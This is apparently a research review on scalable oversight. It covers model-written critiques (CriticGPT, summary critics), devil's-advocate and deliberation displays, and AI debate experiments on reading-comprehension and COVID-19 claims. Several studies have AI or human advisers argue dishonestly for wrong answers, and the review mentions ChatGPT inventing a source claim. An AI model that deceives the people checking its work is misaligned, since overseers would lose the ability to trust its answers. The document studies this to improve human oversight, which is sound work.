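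A high threshold can still be right if a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no. Benk and Miller introduce their study with the example of forensic analysts who use AI to identify suspects, where a false match could mean accusing an innocent person. With a d′ of 1 and equal numbers of true and false matches, a criterion of 1.16 is ideal if a false match is about 3.2 times as bad as a missed one. A criterion of 0.82 is ideal if it is about 2.3 times as bad. So whether recommendations made people's standards worse depends on how bad each mistake is, which the word puzzle did not specify.

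The result for sensitivity is arguably more worrying than the one for the criterion. Neither the people who saw the AI's recommendations nor those who saw only the evidence were significantly better at telling real themes from false ones than people who had no AI. Yet copying an AI that was right about 70% of real themes and 70% of false ones would give a d′ of 1.05, so its advice should have helped unless people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

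## Does it help to attach an objection to the answer?

A display can keep the AI's answer visible and add an objection. The objection can target the AI's answer, the answer the user had in mind, or the difference between the two. Objections to AI answers have helped people find more faults, but mostly in tasks where the answers usually had faults. Objecting to the user's view, whatever it was, made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, both wrong and right. Explaining why the AI's choice differed from the usual human one improved people's own skills but didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes.

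### Faults in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write critiques of short summaries. In one example, someone had asked about the setting of a story about a king, and the summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game. (The king's name is "Minecraft Steve".)

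The researchers asked evaluators to list as many faults in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by the model and could copy any of them into their list. Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults and spent about the same time on each.

But some of those faults might not have been real. To check this, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers then judged which of the evaluators' criticisms were valid:

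| | Without critiques | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, so the evaluators don't seem to have accepted the model's suggestions blindly. But because they made more criticisms overall, they made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. Even with eight critiques to choose from, they missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time.

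For summaries written by the model, evaluators found something to criticise in 78% of cases when they saw critiques and 54% when they didn't. With critiques, the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted flaws, so it's harder to tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Most of the extra criticisms were about minor faults.

An answer can be flawed even when a model raises no convincing objection to it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, which suggests that even large models detected flaws they didn't put into words.

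### Bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did something similar for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To get examples with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them.

One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT's objection was that someone could bypass this check by giving another folder a similar name. This kind of objection makes an answer easier to check because a programmer can confirm it without trusting CriticGPT. In this case, the programmer can see that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

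CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to contractors' critiques in 63% of cases. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints, and McAleese and colleagues describe the rate of such comments as still quite high.

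There is a trade-off between missing bugs and inventing them, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. The researchers controlled the length by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

quality score + λ × number of comments

The quality score came from a model trained on human ratings. A larger λ leads to longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers didn't know which value would help human evaluators most.

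Contractors also wrote reviews starting from a critique by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These reviews were more comprehensive than those by contractors alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than reviews by contractors alone. So CriticGPT seems to have found most of the bugs, while people mainly removed bad objections.

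### When most answers are right

In these code reviews, the program always contained a known bug. But when a user checks a good AI's answers, most of them are right, so even a fairly good critic will object mostly to right answers.

Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic will object to 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones. So 18 of its 26 objections, or 69%, are to right answers.

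The objection is still informative, since it raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 10% to 31%. But the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Here is what happens with the same critic at other error rates:

| AI's error rate | Share of objections that fall on right answers | Accuracy if the user rejects every answer the critic objects to | Accuracy if the user accepts everything |
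| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 92% | 80% | 98% |

This critic would look excellent in an experiment where half the answers are wrong. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, a user who always followed the critic would do worse than one who ignored it, unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

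Users can do better by reading the objections and dismissing the bad ones, as the contractors did. At a 10% error rate, the critic improves accuracy if users are less than 44% as likely to believe an objection to a right answer as one to a wrong answer. For example, if they believed 90% of the objections to wrong answers and 30% of the objections to right ones, their accuracy would be 91.8%. At a 2% error rate, the limit falls to about 8%. Objections like the one about "/safedir" could meet that standard, but a vague warning about an unfamiliar software library probably wouldn't.

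McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had marked as flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Where it found a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers thought the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Most of the objections therefore made little difference to the rating, although some may have identified small faults.

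Second raters who saw answers marked as flawless, with no critique attached, rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The difference probably arose partly because CriticGPT picked out worse answers and partly because its critiques directed raters to faults they would have missed. But raters may also have believed some false objections, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

### Later experiments with critiques

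CriticGPT and the summary critic are both much weaker than current models. A better critic should invent fewer faults, but the ones it does invent might be more convincing. Later experiments don't settle which effect matters more, partly because they are small or test something slightly different.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 people answer hard exam questions with different amounts of help. At one stage they saw two AI answers, at the next they also saw two AI critiques comparing those answers, and at a further stage they also saw critiques of the critiques. The AI models were two sizes of Qwen2.5.

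| What people saw | Maths, larger model | Maths, smaller model | English, smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | 44% | 44% | 34% |
| Two AI answers | 69% | 53% | 59% |
| Answers and critiques | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| Answers, critiques and critiques of those | 66% | 55% | 64% |

Wen and colleagues consider the results promising, but most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgments per stage. If that is right, adding critiques produced one, two and five more correct judgments in the three cases. The extra layer then made people slightly less accurate in all three. These critiques also gave their own verdict, so they were partly second opinions.

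In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of factual statements with several kinds of AI assistance. Only search results with selected evidence made their ratings significantly more accurate, and they helped significantly more than a debate did.

Showing several people the same critique might also make their mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show an effect, and closer agreement could mean the critique was right. But if the critique misses something important, a second reviewer who relies on it is less likely to notice.

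### Objecting to whatever the user thinks

A devil's advocate argues against a person's view regardless of whether it is right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI in this role with 140 people, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone first made their own choice, then saw what the AI had to offer and decided again. There were three displays:

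- **Recommender:** the AI's choice, with the words that counted for and against it.
- **Analyzer:** words for and against every category and no recommendation, although it highlighted two likely categories. This is close to Miller's evaluative AI.
- **Devil's advocate:** only the words that counted against the user's choice, along with an alternative to consider. It objected even when the AI agreed with the user.

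The AI was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and the researchers told participants which. In a pilot study, people working alone were correct about 80% of the time.

People did best with the recommender when the AI was more accurate, and tended to do best with the analyzer when it was less accurate. In both cases, people were significantly less accurate with the devil's advocate than with the best display.

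Ma and colleagues write in their summary that the devil's advocate consistently reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. The evidence for increased underreliance is fairly clear, at least with the more accurate AI, where people with the devil's advocate rejected significantly more right answers than people with the recommender. The devil's advocate also significantly reduced overreliance compared with the recommender when the AI was less accurate, but with the more accurate AI, they report a significant reduction only compared with the analyzer. The more accurate AI was wrong on only 2 of the 20 items, so there were few chances to observe overreliance.

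The base-rate problem is especially severe for an adviser that always objects. If people are right 80% of the time on their own, 80% of its objections are to correct answers. Since it objects to every answer, people can judge an objection only by its content, which in this case was a few highlighted words.

An AI that objected only when it disagreed would give people more information. Suppose there are two possible answers, the user is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 26% of the time, and the user will be wrong in 69% of those cases. (These figures match the earlier example by coincidence.) If the AI is right only 65% of the time, the user will be wrong in 32% of the disagreements. So objecting only when the AI disagrees helps if the AI is better at the task than the user, but objections from a worse AI will usually be mistaken.

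People also didn't want to keep using the devil's advocate, no matter how accurate the AI was. This reluctance might matter more at work than in a short experiment, because at work they could learn to click past it.

### Discussing the disagreement

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, let people argue with the AI. The 153 participants, who had all been admitted to a graduate programme, predicted whether a university would admit each of four applicants. One group worked without the AI. Another made a prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and how much each part of the application had contributed to it.

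The third group first rated how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, helped or hurt the applicant. They then saw the AI's weights next to their own, and a chatbot pointed out the differences and invited them to discuss them.

| | Recommendation and explanation | Deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
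| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Accuracy and overreliance improved significantly, while the increase in underreliance was not significant. The discernment measure used for the earlier experiments, calculated from these averages, is 0.17 with the recommendation and 0.54 with deliberation, which suggests that deliberation did more than make people doubtful.

An increase in underreliance could still have gone unnoticed. The published standard deviations give a 95% range for the change, from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 14. If the true rise was 3 points, deliberation would be more accurate than a recommendation when the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. If the true rise was 14 points, that threshold would fall to about 56%.

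If the result is real, though, deliberation may have avoided the devil's advocate's side effect because the chatbot concentrated on actual disagreements, which is the most obvious difference between the two. It treated a difference of 15 percentage points on an attribute as a conflict, and the median case had only one conflict. A user whose reasoning matched the AI's therefore had little reason to abandon a correct answer.

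People could also find faults in the AI's reasoning without knowing the right answer. The AI raised an applicant's chances by 11 points for being from the US and lowered them by 4 for being from Asia, because of a bias in its training data. Of the 48 people in the deliberation group, 15 noticed this kind of bias. The researchers had deliberately included two applicants from each place, so some of the benefit may have come from the flaw being unusually easy to see.

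The AI also gave ground. After a discussion, it changed its weight for an attribute to

[(1 − U) × AI's weight + S × user's weight] / (1 − U + S)

where U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the user's argument, both between 0 and 1. If the AI gave an applicant's grades +13 points and the user gave them −5, then with U = 0.2 and S = 0.6 the AI would move to about +5. A language model rated the strength of the argument on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, so a well-phrased but mistaken argument could still move the AI. This probably made it easier for people to stick to their own views. The median participant moved only about 9% of the way towards the AI's prediction, compared with 54% in the group that got a recommendation.

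Sticking to one's own view normally increases underreliance. The increase is small if people could already solve most of the cases the AI got right without its help. That is possible here because the researchers chose four cases that the AI got right only about half the time. The deliberation group was also not significantly more accurate than the people who had no AI. Deliberation may therefore have mainly protected people from bad advice, without helping them make much use of good advice.

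Finally, these participants spent seven times as long on each decision and had to think about every attribute before seeing the AI's opinion. The group with recommendations also made a prediction first, so committing to an answer can't alone explain the difference. But filling in all the weights and thinking for another three minutes might explain it, even without a chatbot. Ma and colleagues didn't test these features separately, and they caution that the result may not hold for easier cases where the AI is usually right.

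### Explaining why the AI's choice differs from the user's

Buçinca and colleagues predicted what a typical person would choose instead of asking people what they thought, as the deliberation system did. In one of their exercise problems, Natalie is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. According to the display, many people would choose resistance training, but the AI suggests pilates. The reason given is that pilates is better for flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle.

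To find the typical choice, the researchers trained one model on ordinary people's answers and another on an exercise expert's. They compared the exercises the two models suggested on intensity and on the person's goals and preferences, then had GPT-4 turn the differences into an explanation.

Participants did 5 problems alone, then 14 with one of the displays, then another 5 alone. Each problem had seven options. The AI was right on 10 of the 14, but the researchers controlled when it was wrong. The last five problems measured how much people had learned, after adjusting for how well they did on the first five:

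| | Accuracy with the display | Overreliance | Accuracy alone afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the typical choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | – | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the user's own stated choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The contrast with the typical choice had a significant advantage over the one-sided explanation, but only of about 0.4 problems out of five. It's unclear how long the benefit lasted, because the test came right after the training. The contrast also helped people who scored high on open-minded thinking more than those who scored low (52% against 42%).

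Attaching an objection didn't improve people's decisions while they were using it. Accuracy was about the same as with the one-sided explanation, and overreliance was identical. When the AI was wrong, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without an AI.

Contrasting the AI's answer with the person's actual choice didn't help people learn significantly more than a one-sided explanation did. It also made them feel less competent and less free to decide than a contrast with a predicted choice. Other research has found that people rely less on an AI if they have to answer first, but overreliance here was just as high. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanation of why the user's choice was worse than the AI's may have been persuasive enough to cancel that benefit. The devil's advocate also criticised the user's choice, but it didn't claim the AI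 had a better answer.

The researchers also produced the AI's mistakes in a way that made them hard to detect from the contrast. When the AI was supposed to be wrong, it recommended the most popular wrong exercise and compared it with the next most popular wrong one, so the explanation might not have mentioned Natalie's best option. Contrasting a wrong AI answer with a correct human one could work differently, particularly if the explanation also included the advantages of the human's choice, but this experiment never showed people such a contrast.

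## Does it help if the two sides can answer each other?

Most of these displays showed users why an answer might be wrong, but not how the AI would respond to that objection. In a debate, each side can respond to the other. In two experiments, people who judged debates about a story they couldn't read were right 84% and 88% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than people who heard a single adviser. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and much of the gain may have come from hearing a second side, whether or not it replied to the first.

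### Why lies might be hard to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent will expose dishonesty. They treat the claim as a hypothesis to test, since it may hold only for some questions and judges.

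One of their examples shows why replies might matter. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advise a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's best guess changes with each statement. Separate cases for Alaska and Bali would probably have described the scenery and the beaches without mentioning passports.

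Replies can also keep an argument short, because the debaters only have to pursue the point they disagree about. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check a hundred. Alice has to say how many of her primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 above 50, so if her two figures add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about seven splits, only one number is left and the judge checks it. For a range up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

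In Irving and colleagues' theoretical analysis, a judge who reads one argument can settle questions whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them. Each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. With enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go. The result assumes that both sides argue perfectly, and Irving and colleagues describe it as only an analogy for debates with real AI systems and people.

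The disagreement also has to end in something the judge can check. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. "AI Safety via Debate" describes an informal test of this idea, a game in which two people saw a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but each debater could reveal one pixel. If the honest player said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then the spot just above or below it should also be green. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they did not run a formal experiment.

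In their proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Experiments usually assign the debaters opposite answers, so one of them has to defend a wrong answer.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

Four experiments have tested whether letting the two sides answer each other helps human judges, using questions from QuALITY, a difficult reading test. Its stories are mostly science fiction, so general knowledge helps little.

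In the first experiment, the two sides did not reply to each other. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the correct or an incorrect answer to each question. The final set contained 2,944 arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three snippets of the story as evidence. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

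The 194 judges had 90 seconds to search the story and consult whatever else they were given:

| What judges had | Accuracy | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 72.3–74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 57 seconds |

(The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer.)

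The snippets helped judges, but adding arguments didn't help them further. Judges spent only three seconds longer when they also had two arguments, totaling up to about 170 words. They probably skimmed the arguments, or read them instead of searching the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges were slightly more likely to choose the answer with the longer argument, although length was unrelated to which answer was right.

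The researchers suspected that the arguments failed partly because neither responded to the other. They tested this in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired writers to add a reply to each argument.

One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The side arguing for the wrong answer inferred the bounty hunters from a hint. The other side replied that the story never mentions any, and quoted the ship telling its passengers that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This seems to be the kind of refutation that debate relies on.

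On average, however, the replies didn't help. The 16 judges had performed best out of 32 in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could also decline to answer, which they did about 7% of the time:

| | Right at first | Right after the second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story and snippets | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |

When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to decline if unsure, the share of right answers rose by 4.1 points after the replies. But it also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw no arguments, so the replies seem to have contributed little. No difference between having arguments and not having them was statistically significant. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average, and gave higher ratings to those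 for the correct answer.

### Two experiments that found a benefit

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who could see only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. These made up 3.5% of the story on average. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and most were experienced debaters, including 12 members of the New York University debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and were about 68% as long.

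The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they asked for another round. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, which is only slightly better, because the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Being 99% sure of a wrong answer scores about −6.6. When they questioned a human consultant instead, judges averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by stopping at 50%.

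The fourth experiment, in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo instead of human debaters. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a language model rated most persuasive. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

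Judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 78% of the time with a consultant. On a separate set of 24 questions, people with no help were right 60% of the time. People who can read the whole story are right about 89% of the time on questions of this type, and probably more often on the ones used here, because the researchers chose unambiguous questions. So judges who saw only the quotations and arguments in a debate did nearly as well as people who read the story. Judges' confidence was also informative. In debates where they couldn't ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were right.

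### What made the difference?

| | Replies | What judges saw of the story | Accuracy with both sides | Accuracy in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | None | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74%, same evidence without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | One per side | All of it, for up to five minutes | 72% | 75%, same evidence without arguments |
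| Michael and colleagues | Until the judge stopped | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, one consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds | Quotations only | 88% | 78%, one consultant |

The last column matters most: the first two experiments compared evidence plus arguments with the same evidence alone, while the other two compared two advisers with one. These results are compatible because two advisers can be much better than one even if neither adds anything to well-chosen evidence. To find out whether the arguments themselves helped, the later experiments would also have needed human judges who saw only the quotations.

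Hiding the story probably mattered too, because it made the judges depend on the debaters. In the earlier experiments, judges who doubted an argument could search the story, so the arguments had less to add. But debates can outperform consultancies without hidden evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that debates about COVID-19 claims raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancies left it at about 60%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates about little-known technologies raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancies didn't improve it.

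Verified quotations are probably necessary for this kind of question. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The researchers warn that without verification, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. ChatGPT did much the same when it claimed Wikipedia ranked Joe Torre third. But the snippets in the two unsuccessful experiments also came from the actual story, so quotations can't explain why the later experiments succeeded.

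More time doesn't explain it either. In the pilot for the single-turn experiment, accuracy hardly changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds, and the two-turn experiment, which allowed five minutes, found no benefit. Questions from the judge don't explain it, since accuracy was identical in Khan and colleagues' debates with and without them.

The debaters' skill is a more plausible factor. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in both roles, and judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate had no advantage. Repeated quotations made up 35% of the quoted text in GPT-4's debates, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges gave GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, though they gave people only 2.5. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74%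 when it argued for the right answer, perhaps because they could tell when it was defending a wrong answer but could never be sure that it was defending the right one.

### Do the replies themselves help?

Adding an opponent lets the judge hear evidence that a single adviser would have left out, even if neither side can reply to the other. Allowing replies also lets each side criticise what the other has said.

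The judges' mistakes suggest that missing evidence was a large part of the problem. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies studied by Michael and colleagues, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of mistaken consultancies. Judges could ask for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it. An opponent could have quoted the missing evidence in an opening statement, without either side replying to the other. Milgrom and Roberts's theory of competing advocates would predict this benefit.

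Replies also seem to matter. In a quarter of the debates between people that the judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either side could respond. In about a fifth, the honest debater did not answer the other side's arguments, and Khan and colleagues report a similar share (26%) for their AI debaters. None of the judges they surveyed said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

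But these observations are about debates that went wrong, and replies may have caused mistakes in other debates by giving the dishonest side another chance to persuade. The direct test is to compare debates with and without replies. Of the four experiments, only the two-turn experiment did something like this with people, and it found no gain. Two studies with AI judges varied the number of rounds, where a one-round debate was two independent arguments with no replies. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues got the best results after one or two.

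AI judges may be a poor guide here, since weaker ones seem to have trouble following long exchanges. Even so, the evidence for showing people arguments from both sides is much stronger than the evidence for letting the two sides answer each other.

The most common problem in debates was that the honest side chose its evidence badly. This contributed to 46% of mistakes in debates between people and 67% in debates between AI systems. More skilled debaters should choose poor evidence less often, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

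### Is a consultant a fair comparison?

A real assistant is usually right more than half the time. The results from Michael and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, leaving them right 60% of the time. If about half the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% with consultants means they were right about 88% of the time with honest ones, slightly more than the 84% they achieved with debates.

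Suppose judges had behaved the same way with a consultant who was right more often:

| How often the adviser is right | Judge's accuracy with the adviser | Accuracy from always accepting the advice | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| 86% | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% | 84% |

A debate would therefore stop being better than a single adviser once the adviser was right about 86% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because people would trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. But the accuracy of a debate doesn't depend on how often the AI's own answer is right, as long as the AI can argue both sides well. This could make debate useful when nobody knows how reliable the AI is.

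In open consultancy, the adviser picks its own side, which avoids the artificial even split. Recchia and colleagues attribute the term to Roger (2024), who used it for a stricter procedure. In Roger's version, an AI chooses an answer and justifies it, an evaluator rates how likely the answer is to be right, and that rating becomes the reward for training the AI. Roger argues that this training matters because an adviser that has learned to be convincing is harder to beat. Kenton and colleagues used the term for advisers without this training, as did Recchia and colleagues, who note that even this weaker version is hard to beat reliably.

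Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one AI defends the answer it chooses and another must argue against it. The judges, which were language models, were about equally convinced by a consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they judged much more accurately when the first AI was wrong and somewhat less accurately when it was right. Two-sided displays without replies had much the same effect on people.

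The AI usually chose the right answer, so the losses counted for more than if it had been right half the time. When the judge couldn't see the source text, open consultancy led to higher accuracy overall than open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. So debate's clear advantage over an adviser with an assigned answer disappeared when the adviser could choose which answer to defend.

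Sudhir and colleagues (2025) also criticise ordinary consultancy as a benchmark. Recchia and colleagues report that Sudhir's group proposes measuring how strongly a procedure encourages advisers to tell the truth instead of deceiving the judge. An even split is easier to defend for this purpose than for estimating how accurate a user would be with a real assistant.

In the human consultancies, honest advisers convinced the judge about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a gap of 48 points. In the human debates, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, a gap of 68 points. This gap is not the study's own metric, but when half the advisers are honest, it always equals twice the judge's percentage accuracy minus 100, so it adds no information to the accuracy figures. These results suggest that honesty gave a larger advantage in debate than in consultancy when skilled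 people were arguing. When GPT-4 was arguing, the gap was about 56 points for debates and 61 for consultancies.

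## Do people take from the two sides only what they already believe?

Letting the two sides reply to each other won't help a judge who has already decided which one to believe. Someone with firm views can read a balanced pair of arguments, accept the one they like, find fault with the other, and end up more certain than before. The classic experiment on this is almost fifty years old, and its most famous finding is less certain than its reputation suggests. In newer experiments with AI debates, many people changed their minds, mostly toward the correct answer.

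### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two supposed studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. Some of the students supported the death penalty and others opposed it. Each student read one study that seemed to confirm their existing belief and one that seemed to contradict it.

Both groups found the study supporting their own side more convincing, and both reported that their beliefs had moved further toward that side. Lord and colleagues concluded that giving two opposed groups the same mixed evidence can push their views further apart.

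A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, or odds of 4 to 1. Two equally good studies with opposite results should cancel out. If each is strong enough to change the odds by a factor of 3, the odds go up to 12 to 1 and back down to 4 to 1. But if this person finds fault with the unwelcome study and lets it change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, they end up at 8 to 1, or 89%. Someone who starts at 20% and discounts the other study by the same amount ends up at 11%. Reading the same evidence has widened the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 78.

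Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a likely mechanism. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker than arguments they agreed with. This is partly reasonable, since a surprising claim deserves more checking than one that fits what a person already knows. It becomes a problem when people hardly check the arguments they agree with.

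The evidence that people's views become more extreme is weaker, because it relies on the students' own reports of how their beliefs had changed rather than on measured changes. Someone who has just spent several minutes finding fault with the other side may feel more strongly about an issue and say so, but still give the same opinion as before if asked again.

Later studies give more support to the idea that people read evidence with bias than to the idea that their views become more extreme. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. People's judgments of the essays were substantially biased, and this bias correlated with the attitude change they reported. The researchers also found polarization on the death penalty, but this was again in the change people reported.

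*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes two changes that had both been called "polarization". Some people go from a moderate view to an extreme one, while others start out neutral and arrive at a moderate view. Only the first is what most people would call polarization, and the paper found that it happens, but not often, after people see mixed evidence. It also suggests that merely thinking about the topic may be what changes people's views.

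The death-penalty experiment is also a limited guide to how people check an AI's answer, because it could show that the students disagreed more but not whether they became less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers.

### Sceptics judge claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the US and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

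The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They first gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, asked questions along the way, and answered again. A session took about 11 minutes. The AI advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges couldn't look at the sources.

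Here is how often the judges were right before and after, in 448 sessions of each kind:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups of judges about equally. Those with mainstream beliefs gained 6.9 points and the sceptics gained 7.0. According to the paper's summary, the improvement was greatest for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, but that figure is the difference between their final scores after debates (71.1%) and after consultancies (55.9%).

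The two groups differed mainly in how they responded to consultants. When a consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in about 60% of sessions, while sceptics did so in 39%. It isn't clear why, and the difference may be partly due to chance. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judges' beliefs, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

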